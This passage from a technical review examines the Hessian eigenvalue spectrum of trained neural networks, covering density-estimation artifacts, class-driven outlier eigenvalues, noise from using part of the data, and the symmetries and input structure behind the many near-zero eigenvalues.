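Smoothing makes eigenvalues very close to zero look the same as exact zeros in these density plots, so the tall spike at zero doesn't show that most eigenvalues are exactly zero. A Gaussian with a variance of 0.00001 has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so an eigenvalue of 0.0001 produces almost the same curve as an eigenvalue of zero. The heights of the two curves at zero differ by 0.05 percent. Two equal groups of eigenvalues merge into a single peak unless they are more than about 0.006 apart.

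The difference between 0.0001 and zero can matter. Ten million eigenvalues of 0.0001 add up to 1,000, ten times the sum of the ten outliers in the example above. A step of length 10 along one such direction raises the loss by 0.005, if the quadratic expansion still holds at that distance. The expansion predicts no change along an exactly flat direction. A distance of 10 is not extreme for a large network. In *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020) trained the same VGG-16 classifier at two learning rates and found that the weights ended 67 and 146 away from where they started.

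Smoothing also distorts sums over the bulk, because an eigenvalue of exactly zero, smoothed at this width, has an average absolute value of about 0.0025. A figure such as the share of almost 50 percent is therefore meaningful only if it is computed from the unsmoothed nodes.

Narrower curves alone do not solve the problem, because there are only 90 nodes and few lie in the bulk. Repeated multiplication by the Hessian amplifies the probe's components along the largest eigenvalues, so the recurrence locates those first. *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru, 2021) proves that about 12/t steps, with enough probes, bring the average error in the eigenvalues below t times the distance between the largest and smallest. For eigenvalues spread over a range of 10, guaranteeing an average error of 0.0001 would take about 1.2 million steps.

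That bound holds for every symmetric matrix, but the spectrum of a Hessian with a few outliers is easier to estimate. *Improved Spectral Density Estimation via Explicit and Implicit Deflation* (2024) shows that once the recurrence has found the large eigenvalues almost exactly, the remaining error depends mainly on the size of the next largest eigenvalues. If those are about 0.4, reaching an average error of 0.0001 still requires thousands of steps.

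Granziol, Wan and Garipov preferred to plot the nodes without smoothing. For a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, about 37 percent of the total weight was on negative nodes. Almost all of that weight was on a single node at −0.0003, and without it the negative share was 0.05 percent. That node probably represents a great many eigenvalues on both sides of zero, since a literal reading would require more than five million directions to curve downward by exactly 0.0003.

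In their later work on batch size, Granziol and colleagues used the node nearest zero to estimate the fraction of zero eigenvalues. At some points in training, the estimate dropped sharply because the recurrence had split the weight near zero between two nodes. Combining the two nodes closest to zero gave steadier estimates. They also regarded values around 10⁻⁷ as indistinguishable from rounding error on a GPU. The node nearest zero came close to that limit for the Gauss-Newton matrix, but for the full Hessian the combined value stayed further from it.

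Granziol (2020), in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, found no gap between the zero eigenvalues and the rest in a VGG-16 at the end of training on CIFAR-100. Standard random-matrix models of the Gauss-Newton matrix predict such a gap when there are more weights than data. Apart from the spike, most eigenvalues were close to zero, and they became rapidly rarer further out. Without a gap, any count of flat directions depends on the threshold chosen for zero.

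### Negative eigenvalues after training

Sagun and colleagues had found that the negative eigenvalues left after training were tiny compared with the outliers. Ghorbani and colleagues found a similar imbalance on CIFAR-10, where the squared negative eigenvalues contributed 0.025 on their scale and the squared positive ones 0.179. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the contributions were 0.025 and 0.036, and the sums of absolute values were nearly equal, at 0.434 and 0.449. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested that the earlier result reflected small datasets, which a network can fit almost perfectly. Even a much larger network would not reach zero loss on ImageNet.

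Negative eigenvalues need not mean that training stopped at a saddle point. In the two-weight network, the points with ab = 1 form the floor of a valley. At (1.1, 1.1), slightly up one wall, the output is 1.21 and the eigenvalues are 2.63 and −0.21. The loss curves downward there along the direction that is flat on the floor. The point is not a saddle because its gradient is not zero, and moving downhill leads to the floor, where the negative curvature disappears.

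*How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) models a straight valley whose walls vary in steepness along its length. If the weights are slightly up a wall, the loss can curve downward along the valley towards places where the wall is less steep. In this model, the negative curvature is proportional to the remaining loss. This is consistent with the measurements, in which the sum of the negative eigenvalues grew linearly with the training loss.

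Alain and colleagues studied negative curvature in a small convolutional network trained on MNIST by computing the eigenvectors at both ends of the spectrum and measuring the true loss along each. The quadratic expansion was still acceptable for long steps in the direction with the largest positive curvature. It failed in the direction with the most negative curvature once the step exceeded 0.05 times the gradient's component in that direction. The best step length was close to 1/λ when the eigenvalue λ was positive, but had no clear relation to λ when it was negative.

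The negative directions also changed quickly. A direction with negative curvature at step 2,500 had positive curvature at many other steps, while the sharpest directions stayed much the same throughout training. Individually, the negative directions allowed the largest reductions in loss, and these reductions did not shrink during training. The positive directions allowed a larger total reduction because there were far more of them.

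Alain and colleagues ran these tests on one architecture, one optimiser and one dataset, and caution against assuming that the results hold elsewhere. They also computed only the eigenvalues furthest from zero, leaving out more than 99.99 percent of the spectrum. Their results therefore concern a few clearly negative directions and do not show whether the loss curves slightly upward or downward along the millions of directions in the bulk.

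### Noise from using part of the data

To save time, Alain and colleagues computed their eigenvalues on a fixed subset of the training data. Using a subset changes the eigenvalues, because the Hessian of a batch equals the Hessian of the full training set plus a random error. Granziol, Zohren and Roberts calculated the effect for large networks, assuming that the full Hessian has only a few nonzero eigenvalues. The error spreads the zeros into a band from −2ν to 2ν, where the noise level ν is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the number of weights to the batch size. An outlier λ larger than ν moves up to about λ + ν²/λ, and a smaller one disappears into the band.

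If ν is 1, an outlier of 5 appears at 5.2, one of 0.5 is lost in the bulk, and the bulk appears to run from −2 to 2 even though its true eigenvalues are all zero. A batch four times as large halves ν, so the large outlier appears at 5.05 and the bulk runs from −1 to 1.

The theory was tested on a VGG-16 trained on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images. With batches of 128, both the bulk and the outliers spread out compared with the full training set, and the largest eigenvalues were significantly bigger. The predicted largest eigenvalue was within one standard deviation of the average over ten batches, though the measured value varied a lot from batch to batch. The Gauss-Newton matrix showed the same broadening. Its sampling error cannot produce negative eigenvalues, but it can make flat directions look curved.

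The full training set is also a sample of all the images the network might be given, so its Hessian has the same kind of error relative to the Hessian of the loss on new data. Granziol and colleagues concluded that the Hessian of the training set closely resembled that of the distribution the images came from.

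## The class structure behind the few large eigenvalues

Sagun and colleagues counted roughly one outlier eigenvalue per class, but studied only networks with a few thousand weights. Between 2018 and 2020, Vardan Papyan repeated the count on networks with tens of millions of weights and traced the outliers to the average gradients of the examples in each class.

### Which part of the Hessian holds the outliers

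In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), Papyan trained VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which each have ten classes. Papyan computed the ten largest eigenvalues separately, removed them from the matrix and ran the Lanczos method on the remainder, which gave a sharper picture of the bulk. On all three datasets, the Hessian had a bulk around zero and about ten outliers, for both training and test images.

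Papyan then estimated the spectra of the Gauss-Newton matrix G and the residual term separately, for a VGG11 trained on 5,000 MNIST images per class. G had outliers at about the same positions as the Hessian's, and the residual term had none, so the outliers come from G. On the training images, the bulk of G was much narrower than the Hessian's, while the bulk of the residual term closely matched it, so the Hessian's bulk comes mostly from the residual term. On test images, the bulk of G was wider and accounted for the upper edge of the Hessian's bulk.

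Sagun and colleagues had suggested that the residual term is close to zero after training. Papyan found that it was never negligible compared with G, and was sometimes so much larger that G was negligible. In VGG11 networks trained on CIFAR-10, G grew relative to the residual term until about when the training error stopped falling quickly, then shrank until it was negligible by comparison.

With cross-entropy, a better fit shrinks both the residual term and G. With two classes and probability p for the correct one, the factor p(1 − p) in G and the slope 1 − p in the residual term fall in the same proportion as p approaches 1, so a better fit does not by itself make G dominate.

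### Grouping the gradients by class

Papyan, in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019), explained the outliers by rewriting G as a sum over gradients. Let p(i,c,k) be the probability the network gives to class k on example i, whose true class is c, and let g(i,c,k) be the gradient of the loss on that example if its label were k. When k = c, g(i,c,k) is the ordinary training gradient.

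Now consider a small step d, and let u(k) be the rate at which the raw score for class k changes along it. For softmax cross-entropy, the example's contribution to dᵀGd is Σₖ p(k)u(k)² − (Σₖ p(k)u(k))². This is the variance of the rates u(k) under the network's own probabilities. The loss with label k changes at the rate ū − u(k), where ū is the probability-weighted average of the rates, so the same variance is the weighted average of the squared slopes of the loss. Therefore

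G = (1/N) Σ p(i,c,k) g(i,c,k) g(i,c,k)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all N examples and all C labels. It is the Fisher matrix again, with the average over randomly drawn labels written out in full.

G is a second moment, so it averages each gradient times its transpose without first subtracting the mean gradient. The second moment of any group of vectors equals their mean times its own transpose, plus their covariance, and a shared mean can dominate this sum. For example, if every gradient in a group is the same vector of length 1 plus noise, also of length 1, spread evenly over 1,000 other directions, the second moment has an eigenvalue of 1 along the shared vector, while the noise contributes only 0.001 in each of the other directions.

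Papyan applied this identity twice. Averaging the gradients of all examples with true class c and assumed label k gives a cross-class mean, g(c,k). Averaging the cross-class means of class c over the wrong labels gives a class mean, g(c). Let w(c,k) be the sum of p(i,c,k)/N over the examples of class c, and let w(c) be the sum of w(c,k) over the wrong labels. All the averages use the probabilities as weights. Then

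G = G_class + G_cross + G_within + G_correct,

with

- G_class = Σ w(c) g(c) g(c)ᵀ, summed over classes
- G_cross = Σ w(c,k) [g(c,k) − g(c)] [g(c,k) − g(c)]ᵀ, summed over classes and wrong labels
- G_within = (1/N) Σ p(i,c,k) [g(i,c,k) − g(c,k)] [g(i,c,k) − g(c,k)]ᵀ, summed over examples and labels
- G_correct = Σ w(c,c) g(c,c) g(c,c)ᵀ, summed over classes

These formulas are from the 2020 paper. The 2019 version includes the probabilities in the vectors and takes plain averages, but the levels are the same.

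G_class is a sum of C terms with one direction each. In G_cross, each class has C − 1 wrong labels, but the weighted deviations from the class mean sum to zero, leaving C − 2 independent directions per class.

| Part of G | Directions, at most | With 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | C | 10 |
| Cross-class deviations | C(C − 2) | 80 |
| Correct-label means | C | 10 |
| Variation within groups | grows with the number of examples | the rest |

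The correct-label means contribute almost nothing after training, because g(c,c) is the average training gradient of class c, and training drives it towards zero.

### Predicting the outliers and removing them

If the class means cause the outliers, the sizes of the outliers should be predictable from those means, without finding the eigenvalues of G. The nonzero eigenvalues of G_class equal those of the C-by-C matrix of inner products between the scaled class means, which is only 10-by-10 for ten classes. Papyan tested the prediction with three architectures, three ten-class datasets and 20 training-set sizes, from 10 to 5,000 images per class. Papyan trained each combination with 100 learning rates, 18,000 runs in total, and kept the learning rate with the lowest test error.

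The predicted eigenvalues were slightly below the ten largest eigenvalues of G. They cannot be larger, because the other parts of G have no negative eigenvalues, so adding those parts cannot lower any eigenvalue.

The evidence for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, is more limited: two-dimensional plots of the means for ten randomly chosen classes. The cross-class means clustered by the assumed label early in training, but by the true class after about 10 of the 350 epochs for VGG16 and about 18 for ResNet-50.

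In 2020, Papyan tested the attribution on a VGG11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class by subtracting each part from G and estimating the spectrum again. Subtracting G_class removed the ten outliers, which would have remained if its ten directions had pointed elsewhere. Subtracting G_within removed the main bulk, and subtracting G_cross removed a small separate group of eigenvalues. Subtracting G_correct had no clear effect.

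In this network, the small cross-class group lay below the main bulk, so its directions were flatter than most others in which G has nonzero curvature. Papyan's general diagram places this group above the bulk, but Papyan cautions that spectra vary from case to case. The cross-class directions may therefore be sharp in some networks, while others may have only the ten sharp directions from the class means.

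### Features, backpropagated errors and K-FAC

The 2020 paper also explains where the class means of the gradients come from. A layer's features are the outputs of its units, and its backpropagated error is the derivative of the loss with respect to those units' inputs. The gradient for the layer's weight matrix is the product of the previous layer's features and this layer's backpropagated error. Papyan found that the class mean of the gradients is approximately the product of the class means of the features and the errors.

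Papyan measured both the features and the errors in fully connected networks with eight layers of 2,048 units. The features had one outlier per class, which emerged from the bulk in the deeper layers as the class means grew larger and closer to perpendicular. The errors had the same pattern, along with cross-class outliers. The class information in the errors was strongest near the output and faded toward the early layers.

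The largest outlier comes from the global mean, the average over all classes. Papyan used this to explain the finding by Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao that batch normalisation pushes outliers back towards the bulk. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean from the features, which shrinks the class means and the eigenvalues they cause. The class means are still present, but their eigenvalues no longer stand out from the bulk.

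The same structure explains an error in K-FAC, a widely used approximation of G. K-FAC averages the second moments of a layer's features and of its errors separately, then multiplies the two averages. With ten classes, it combines the feature mean of every class with the error mean of every class, giving 100 combinations, whereas G pairs each class's features only with that class's errors. In Papyan's networks, the outliers of K-FAC differed greatly from those of G. Papyan proposed multiplying the two averages within each class and then averaging the results over classes. This matched G much better in the deeper layers, but in the second layer of the CIFAR-10 network it was as far off as K-FAC.

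### A random model with the same outliers

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, showed that very little structure is needed to produce outlier eigenvalues. They ignored the residual term and modelled the gradient of each raw score as a vector shared by all examples plus independent noise. They based this model on measurements of fully connected and convolutional networks. Both before and after training, the gradients of the same score on different examples pointed in similar directions, and the gradients of different scores were nearly perpendicular.

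Substituting this into G gives

G ≈ Σ s(k) P(k,l) s(l)ᵀ + noise,

where the sum runs over pairs of classes, s(k) is the shared vector for score k, and P(k,l) is the average over examples of p(k)(1 − p(k)) when k = l and of −p(k)p(l) otherwise. The first term involves only a few directions, and the noise spreads over many. Outliers appear if the first term is large enough compared with the noise. Otherwise the bulk swallows them.

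Fort and Ganguli simulated 300 examples, ten classes and 1,000 weights. They set the noise so that gradients of the same score had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, in line with real networks. The spectrum had a bulk and nine outliers. About 71 percent of the simulated gradient's squared length lay along the top ten eigenvectors. Other researchers had seen a similar concentration in real networks during training.

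The model also reproduces a rise and fall in the largest eigenvalue during training. The shared vectors grow, which raises the eigenvalue, while the probabilities approach 0 or 1, which shrinks P and lowers the eigenvalue. The growth of the vectors has the larger effect at first, but the shrinking of P outweighs it later. Papyan's measurements of G in VGG11 showed a similar rise and fall.

There are nine outliers rather than ten because adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, which gives P a zero eigenvalue. Fort and Ganguli write that shared vectors of unequal length produce a tenth outlier, but they don't show the data. The first term has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues regardless of the vectors' lengths, so a tenth would need another source. Papyan's decomposition allows ten because it doesn't require the gradient of a score to be the same for examples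 of different classes.

*Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports even fewer large eigenvalues for a ResNet-50 trained on ten classes. Eight lie between 20.5 and 828.6, compared with a typical bulk value of 0.0134, while the ninth is about zero and the tenth is slightly negative. These values come from a single run of ten Lanczos steps, which is too short to establish that the last two outliers are missing. *Hessian Surgery* also cites Papyan when attributing the tiny ninth eigenvalue to the global mean, but Papyan's 2020 paper attributes the largest outlier to the global mean.

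*Dissecting Hessian* (2020) describes clustering by class or by score as a popular explanation of the gap between outliers and bulk, and restates it for each layer's Hessian. The clustering holds at initialization in the two-layer networks it analyses.

### How many sharp directions a classifier has

On this account, the number of sharp directions depends on the number of classes, not the number of weights. In VGG11 with ten classes, ten sharp directions come from the class means and at most 80 more from the cross-class deviations, for a total of at most about three per million weights.

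Papyan proved a version of this for a model simple enough to solve exactly. The classifier has a single layer of weights, and each input is a class-specific vector of length t plus standard Gaussian noise in D dimensions. The classifier gives the correct class probability 1 − α and divides α equally among the others. With b = 2 − αC/(C − 1), the eigenvalues of the expected G are α/(C − 1) times these values:

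- t²(1 − α) + b, for C directions
- t²/C + b, for C(C − 2) directions
- b, for (D − C)(C − 1) directions
- 0, for the remaining D directions

For ten classes, 1,000 input dimensions, t = 10 and α = 0.1, the classifier has 10,000 weights. Ten eigenvalues are about 1.02, 80 are about 0.13, 8,910 are about 0.02 and 1,000 are exactly zero. Doubling the input dimension doubles the number of weights, but all the added eigenvalues are about 0.02 or zero, so there are still only 90 larger ones.

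The rule is less helpful when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, the cross-class deviations can span 998,000 directions, nearly 4 percent of the 27 million weights of Inception V3. Papyan also assumed balanced classes and fewer classes than units in the layer, and expected no separation into bulk and outliers when the classes outnumber the units. Language models predict tokens from vocabularies of tens of thousands, usually more than the number of units in a layer, so the count does not apply to them directly. Papyan left regression, which has no classes, for future work.

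### What remains unexplained about the bulk

The decomposition describes the bulk of G only as what is left after removing the means. It does not predict how the variation within groups spreads over directions, or which of those directions are flat enough to ignore. Fort and Ganguli's model has a bulk because they put independent noise into it, so it cannot explain why real gradients vary as they do.

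The decomposition does not cover the residual term, which supplies most of the Hessian's bulk on training data. For a VGG11 on MNIST test images, Papyan found that this term's spectrum was almost perfectly symmetric around zero and that eigenvalues became rarer with size, roughly following a power law with exponent −2.7. Earlier theoretical work had assumed a semicircular distribution, which has a sharp edge and no such tail. Papyan's papers do not derive the power law from the network or the data.

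Papyan attributed the tall spike at zero to a shortage of data, since VGG11 had 28 million weights and at most 50,000 training images. This explanation holds for G. With ten classes, each image adds at most nine to the rank of G, so at least 27.5 million of its eigenvalues are exactly zero. The residual term has no such low limit per image, so a shortage of data alone does not explain why most of its eigenvalues are also small.

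## Why most eigenvalues are near zero

Sagun and colleagues showed in 2017 that some eigenvalues are near zero because the network has more parameters than training examples. Later work found further causes in the input data and the network's structure. The cause matters when using the flat directions because it determines what else changes as the weights move along them.

### Fewer examples than weights

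Each training example adds the matrix JₙᵀAₙJₙ to the Gauss-Newton matrix G. Jₙ has one row for each of the C outputs, so a step d has no curvature on that example if it leaves all C outputs unchanged to first order. This gives C linear conditions per example, and at most NC for N examples. If the number of weights P is larger than NC, at least P − NC independent directions satisfy all the conditions, and G has at least that many eigenvalues of exactly zero. With softmax cross-entropy, there are at most N(C − 1) conditions, because adding the same constant to all the raw scores doesn't change the loss.

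Sagun and colleagues stated this bound for a network with one output, where at least P − N eigenvalues are zero. They added that real data are redundant, so there can be far fewer than N sizeable eigenvalues. The full Hessian has the same zeros only if the residual term vanishes, and it did not vanish in Papyan's networks.

The argument applies to any architecture, and it explains the exact zeros of G in Papyan's VGG11. But it guarantees fewer zeros as the dataset grows, and soon none. The 2016 experiments on 1,000 MNIST digits included a network with 7,960 weights. The digits impose up to 9,000 conditions, so the bound does not guarantee any zeros, yet most eigenvalues were at or very near zero. The bound also guarantees none for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where about a billion conditions apply to 11 million weights.

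Arjevani objects that the bulk of near-zero eigenvalues persists even in the Hessian of the expected loss, which averages over the whole data distribution and so corresponds to infinitely many examples. For the 18-weight classifier from the 2016 experiments on points in the plane, 12 of the 18 eigenvalues are exactly zero at the minima Arjevani analyses.

For instance, the two-weight network has output abx for an input x, so its Jacobian is (bx, ax), which is a multiple of (b, a) for every x. With two or more examples the bound allows two nonzero eigenvalues, but G still has only one, because doubling a changes the output in the same way as doubling b for every input.

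### Inputs that barely vary

In linear regression, the output is wᵀx and the Hessian is the average of xxᵀ, the input correlation matrix. Its small eigenvalues belong to combinations of input features that are nearly always close to zero. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so raising the weight on one pixel and lowering the weight on its neighbour by the same amount hardly changes the output. In CIFAR-10, Kühn and Rosenow found that 100 of the 3,072 input directions hold 90 percent of the variance. On average, each of these 100 has about 270 times as much variance as each of the other 2,972.

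In typical classification datasets, the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix drop sharply at first, and the many small ones that follow are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, call such a spectrum "sloppy". They found the same shape in the Hessian and the Fisher matrix of trained networks, and they argue that the networks inherit it from their training data.

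The reasoning for linear regression carries over to each layer. If h is the input to a layer, a change ΔW in the layer's weights affects the rest of the network through ΔWh, so a direction in which h barely varies is flat for every unit in the layer. Yang and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues of a layer's block of the Fisher matrix are at most a constant times those of the correlation matrix of h, each repeated once per unit. The constant grows with the size of the weights in later layers. They also proved that the Hessian's eigenvalues sum to at most the total input variance times a factor that depends on the weights. This limits the average eigenvalue but doesn't determine how the total is divided among directions.

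In a fully connected MNIST network with about 0.8 million weights, about 2,500 Hessian eigenvalues, or 0.3 percent, exceeded a threshold that falls as the number of training examples rises.

In their most direct test, they trained networks on unusual datasets whose inputs were not sloppy. These networks did not have sloppy Hessians, and they generalized poorly. This is good evidence that the inputs affect how the eigenvalues are spread out, but it does not show that the inputs create the bulk, because networks with evenly spread inputs can still have a great many zero eigenvalues. In *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, Mao (2025) reports that sloppy inputs are common in vision, language and audio tasks, but says only that they may cause the sloppiness of trained networks.

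### Exact symmetries

A continuous symmetry is a family of weight changes, indexed by a number α, that leaves the loss the same wherever it starts. In the two-weight network, multiplying a by e^α and dividing b by e^α keeps the product ab fixed. Let t(w) be the direction in which the weights begin to move as α rises from zero, which here is (a, −b). The loss has no slope in that direction, so

t(w)ᵀg(w) = 0

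for every w. We can therefore differentiate the equation with respect to w, which gives

(Hessian)t + Tᵀg = 0,

where T is the matrix of derivatives of t. At any point where the gradient g is zero, the Hessian multiplied by t is also zero, so t is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. This holds at saddle points as well as minima. At (1, 1) it gives the direction (1, −1), which is flat in the earlier example.

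Swapping two hidden units is also a symmetry, but it is discrete. It has no continuous path, and therefore no direction t, so it produces no zero eigenvalue.

Kühn and Rosenow analyzed a linear network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs. Its output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ has 400 weights and W₂ has 60. For any invertible 20-by-20 matrix B, replacing W₁ with BW₁ and W₂ with W₂B⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. B has 400 independent entries, and for typical weights each gives a separate flat direction, so 400 of the network's 460 directions are flat. Twenty of these each rescale a single hidden unit, 190 rotate a pair of units into each other, and 190 stretch one mixture of a pair while shrinking another.

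The Hessian therefore has at least 400 zero eigenvalues. The other 60 correspond to the 60 entries of the product W₂W₁, because the weights affect the output only through this product. Widening the hidden layer from 20 units to 200 raises the number of weights to 4,600 but leaves only 60 nonzero eigenvalues.

### Counting zeros in deeper linear networks

Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, counted the nonzero eigenvalues for linear networks of any depth. Let r be the rank of the input correlation matrix, and let q be the smallest of r, C and the widths of the hidden layers. At typical weights,

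number of nonzero eigenvalues of G = q(r + C − q).

Adding layers does not change this number, and neither does widening them once q has reached the smaller of r and C. For the 460-weight network, q is 3, so the formula gives 3 × 20 = 60.

Away from a perfect fit, the residual term adds more. For a network with M weight matrices and m hidden units in total,

number of nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian = 2qm − Mq² + q(r + C).

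Singh and colleagues proved an upper bound on the Hessian's rank that is usually q² higher than this formula gives, and the formula matched the rank in every linear network they tested. For the 460-weight network, the formula gives a rank of 171, so the Hessian has 289 zero eigenvalues at random weights. Once the network fits its targets, the Hessian has 400 zero eigenvalues.

The number of weights grows with the products of neighbouring layer widths, while the number of nonzero eigenvalues grows only with the sum of the widths. A linear network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 units and 10 outputs has 2,794,000 weights. By the formulas, its Hessian has 67,540 nonzero eigenvalues, or 2.4 percent of the total, and G has 7,840.

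The result also helps explain the residual term's many small eigenvalues, which a shortage of data does not account for. In a linear network, this term depends on the data only through the average product of the output errors and the inputs. That matrix has C rows, so its rank is at most C however many examples there are. In the network with 2,794,000 weights, the residual term has at most 59,800 nonzero eigenvalues.

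In networks with ReLU or tanh units, many of the eigenvalues that would be zero under the formula for linear networks are tiny but nonzero. To test whether these matter, Singh and colleagues rebuilt the Hessian of a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, keeping only as many leading eigenvectors as there are nonzero eigenvalues under that formula. The relative error was 0.002 percent. An earlier bound on the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which grows with the number of examples times the number of classes, exceeded the number of weights in the same network.

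Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, used linear networks to test whether the nonzero eigenvalues would still form separate groups if the data were perfectly balanced. They whitened the inputs, rescaling them so that every direction had the same variance, and chose a target matrix with R equal singular values. After training, R² eigenvalues were close to M, the number of layers, and R(D + C − 2R) were close to 1, where D is the number of input directions. The rest were zero.

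Every layer can change the R² entries of the overall matrix where the target is nonzero. A step of length 1, shared equally among M layers, changes such an entry by M × 1/√M = √M, and curvature depends on the square of that change, which is M. Only the first or the last layer can change the entries in the second group, so their curvature is 1. In simulations with two to seven layers, the ratio of the first group's curvature to the second's was close to M.

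Deng and colleagues call the smaller nonzero eigenvalues the bulk, so their theorem is about the gap above the near-zero eigenvalues. A factor of seven is small compared with the gap in trained classifiers, where outliers can be a thousand times as large as typical bulk eigenvalues. Deng and colleagues attribute the zeros to directions outside the support of the data, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the two-weight network has a zero eigenvalue even though data lie along its only input direction.

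### From linear networks to ReLU

Most of these symmetries fail when the hidden units are nonlinear. In a ReLU network, one can still multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output, which gives one exactly zero eigenvalue per hidden unit. For networks with one hidden layer, Singh and colleagues proved that the Hessian has at least that many zero eigenvalues at a perfect fit. But there are far fewer units than weights. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained on CIFAR-10, has 410,880 weights. Rescaling gives 256 exact zeros and the softmax another 128, together less than 0.1 percent of the spectrum.

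Kühn and Rosenow propose that the rest of the bulk consists of directions that would be exactly flat in a linear network and to which the nonlinearity adds only slight curvature. To test this, they varied the network gradually from linear to ReLU, using units that output z when the input z is positive and (1 − ε)z when it is negative, so that ε = 0 gives a linear network and ε = 1 gives ReLU. They used the 460-weight architecture and generated the targets with a copy of the network that had the same weights, so the fit is perfect and the Hessian equals G.

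Along a symmetry direction t of the linear network, the outputs do not change to first order when ε = 0. For small ε they change at a rate proportional to ε, and the curvature, which depends on the square of that rate, is proportional to ε². For Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer, the relation is exact:

G(ε) = (1 − ε/2)² G_linear + (ε/2)² G_absolute,

where G_absolute is the Gauss-Newton matrix of the same network with absolute values as its hidden units. G_linear contributes nothing along t, which leaves only the ε² term.

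In this calculation, almost all bulk eigenvalues grew in proportion to ε² all the way to ReLU, while those of the 20 rescaling directions stayed at zero. Three eigenvalues deviated from this trend and joined the large ones because ReLU outputs are never negative and so have a nonzero mean, much as class means produce outliers in classifiers.

The formula explains why the eigenvalues start at zero, but it does not guarantee that they stay small. At ε = 1 both coefficients are ¼, so the size of the bulk eigenvalues depends on how small G_absolute is along the symmetry directions. In the computed ReLU spectrum, only a small gap separates the 63 large eigenvalues from the bulk.

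The eigenvectors give clearer support. For each one, Kühn and Rosenow measured the fraction of its squared length that lies in the 400-dimensional symmetry subspace of the linear network. This fraction would average 0.87 for a random direction. It was near 0 for the 60 leading eigenvectors, apart from the few associated with the nonzero mean, and near 1 for those in the bulk. With two hidden layers the separation was weaker, with a fraction of about 0.2 for the leading eigenvectors, and most eigenvalues stopped following the ε² trend before the activation function reached ReLU.

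### The test on CIFAR-10

Kühn and Rosenow then tested the 410,880-weight network after ordinary training. For comparison, they built a linear network by keeping the trained weights and removing the ReLUs. They had whitened the 100 input directions with the most variance, leaving the others with much less, and in the linear network they set that remaining variance to zero. The softmax leaves nine effective outputs, so the linear network has 100 × 9 = 900 sharp directions, and the other 409,980 should be flat.

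The predicted flat directions have several sources:

| Source of flatness in the linear comparison | Directions |
|---|---|
| First-layer changes whose effect the later layers cancel | 350,336 |
| Trades between neighbouring layers | 32,768 |
| Softmax ignoring a shared shift | 128 |
| Input directions with little variance | 26,748 |

Most of the predicted flatness arises because the network reduces 3,072 input numbers to ten scores, so most changes to the first layer have no effect on the output. Low-variance inputs account for about 7 percent of the flat directions. The number of examples does not guarantee any flat directions, because 50,000 images with nine conditions each give 450,000 conditions, more than the number of weights.

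Of the 5,000 eigenvectors of the trained network's Hessian with the largest eigenvalues, the top 900 had almost no overlap with the predicted flat subspace, apart from nine outliers. A random direction would have an overlap of 0.998. Together, the 5,000 eigenvectors covered 95 percent of the predicted sharp subspace, compared with about 1.2 percent for 5,000 random directions.

This is strong evidence that the linear comparison identifies the sharp directions, but weaker evidence about the bulk. Kühn and Rosenow did not compute the other 405,880 eigenvectors. They inferred that these lie almost entirely in the flat subspace because they share only the remaining 5 percent of the sharp subspace. But nearly any direction in a space this large overlaps heavily with a subspace that omits only 900 dimensions. The test also does not measure how close to zero the remaining eigenvalues are.

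Whitening the inputs made the prediction easier to confirm. When the network was trained on inputs with their original variances, coverage fell to 88 percent, and the spectrum had no visible break at the 900th eigenvalue. In that case, low-variance inputs and broken symmetries both affect the spectrum, and the test cannot separate their effects.

The network was also unlike those used in practice. It had no biases and reached only about 53 percent test accuracy, which is normal for a plain fully connected network on CIFAR-10. Training did not end exactly at a critical point. Kühn and Rosenow's only convolutional example is a linear network with 201 weights. Its 11 flattest eigenvectors matched the symmetries of a version of the network whose input wraps around at the edges. They expect the mechanism to extend to the fully connected parts of transformers, but they did not test a transformer.

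### A symmetric network nearby

Arjevani explains the clusters in the spectrum through symmetries of the Hessian. If a rotation or reflection of weight space leaves the Hessian unchanged, applying it to an eigenvector gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. A large group of such transformations can force many eigenvalues to be equal, including many at zero.

These transformations need not be symmetries of the network. The 18-weight classifier separates clusters centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and at the minima Arjevani studies, its first layer uses only the sum of the two coordinates. If we swap the two columns of a small change in the first-layer weights, the swapped change has the same effect on the input (x₁, x₂) as the original has on (x₂, x₁). Swapping the coordinates doesn't change the distribution of either cluster, so the two weight changes have equal curvature on average.

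Removing the two output biases gives a nearby network with 16 weights and 16 such transformations of its Hessian. This Hessian has ten zero eigenvalues, and the other six form three pairs of equal eigenvalues. Restoring the biases breaks the symmetry and gives the Hessian 12 zeros, one equal pair and four single eigenvalues. The largest pair splits into the two outliers of the 2016 experiments.

The symmetric reference problem has k clusters with perpendicular centres. Arjevani's network without biases has 8k² weights (1,800 for 15 classes). At the minima studied, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues (29 for 15 classes) stay away from zero as k grows. One eigenvalue occurs k − 1 times, and moving the centres back to random positions splits it into k − 1 outliers. This would explain why the number of outliers tracks the number of classes.

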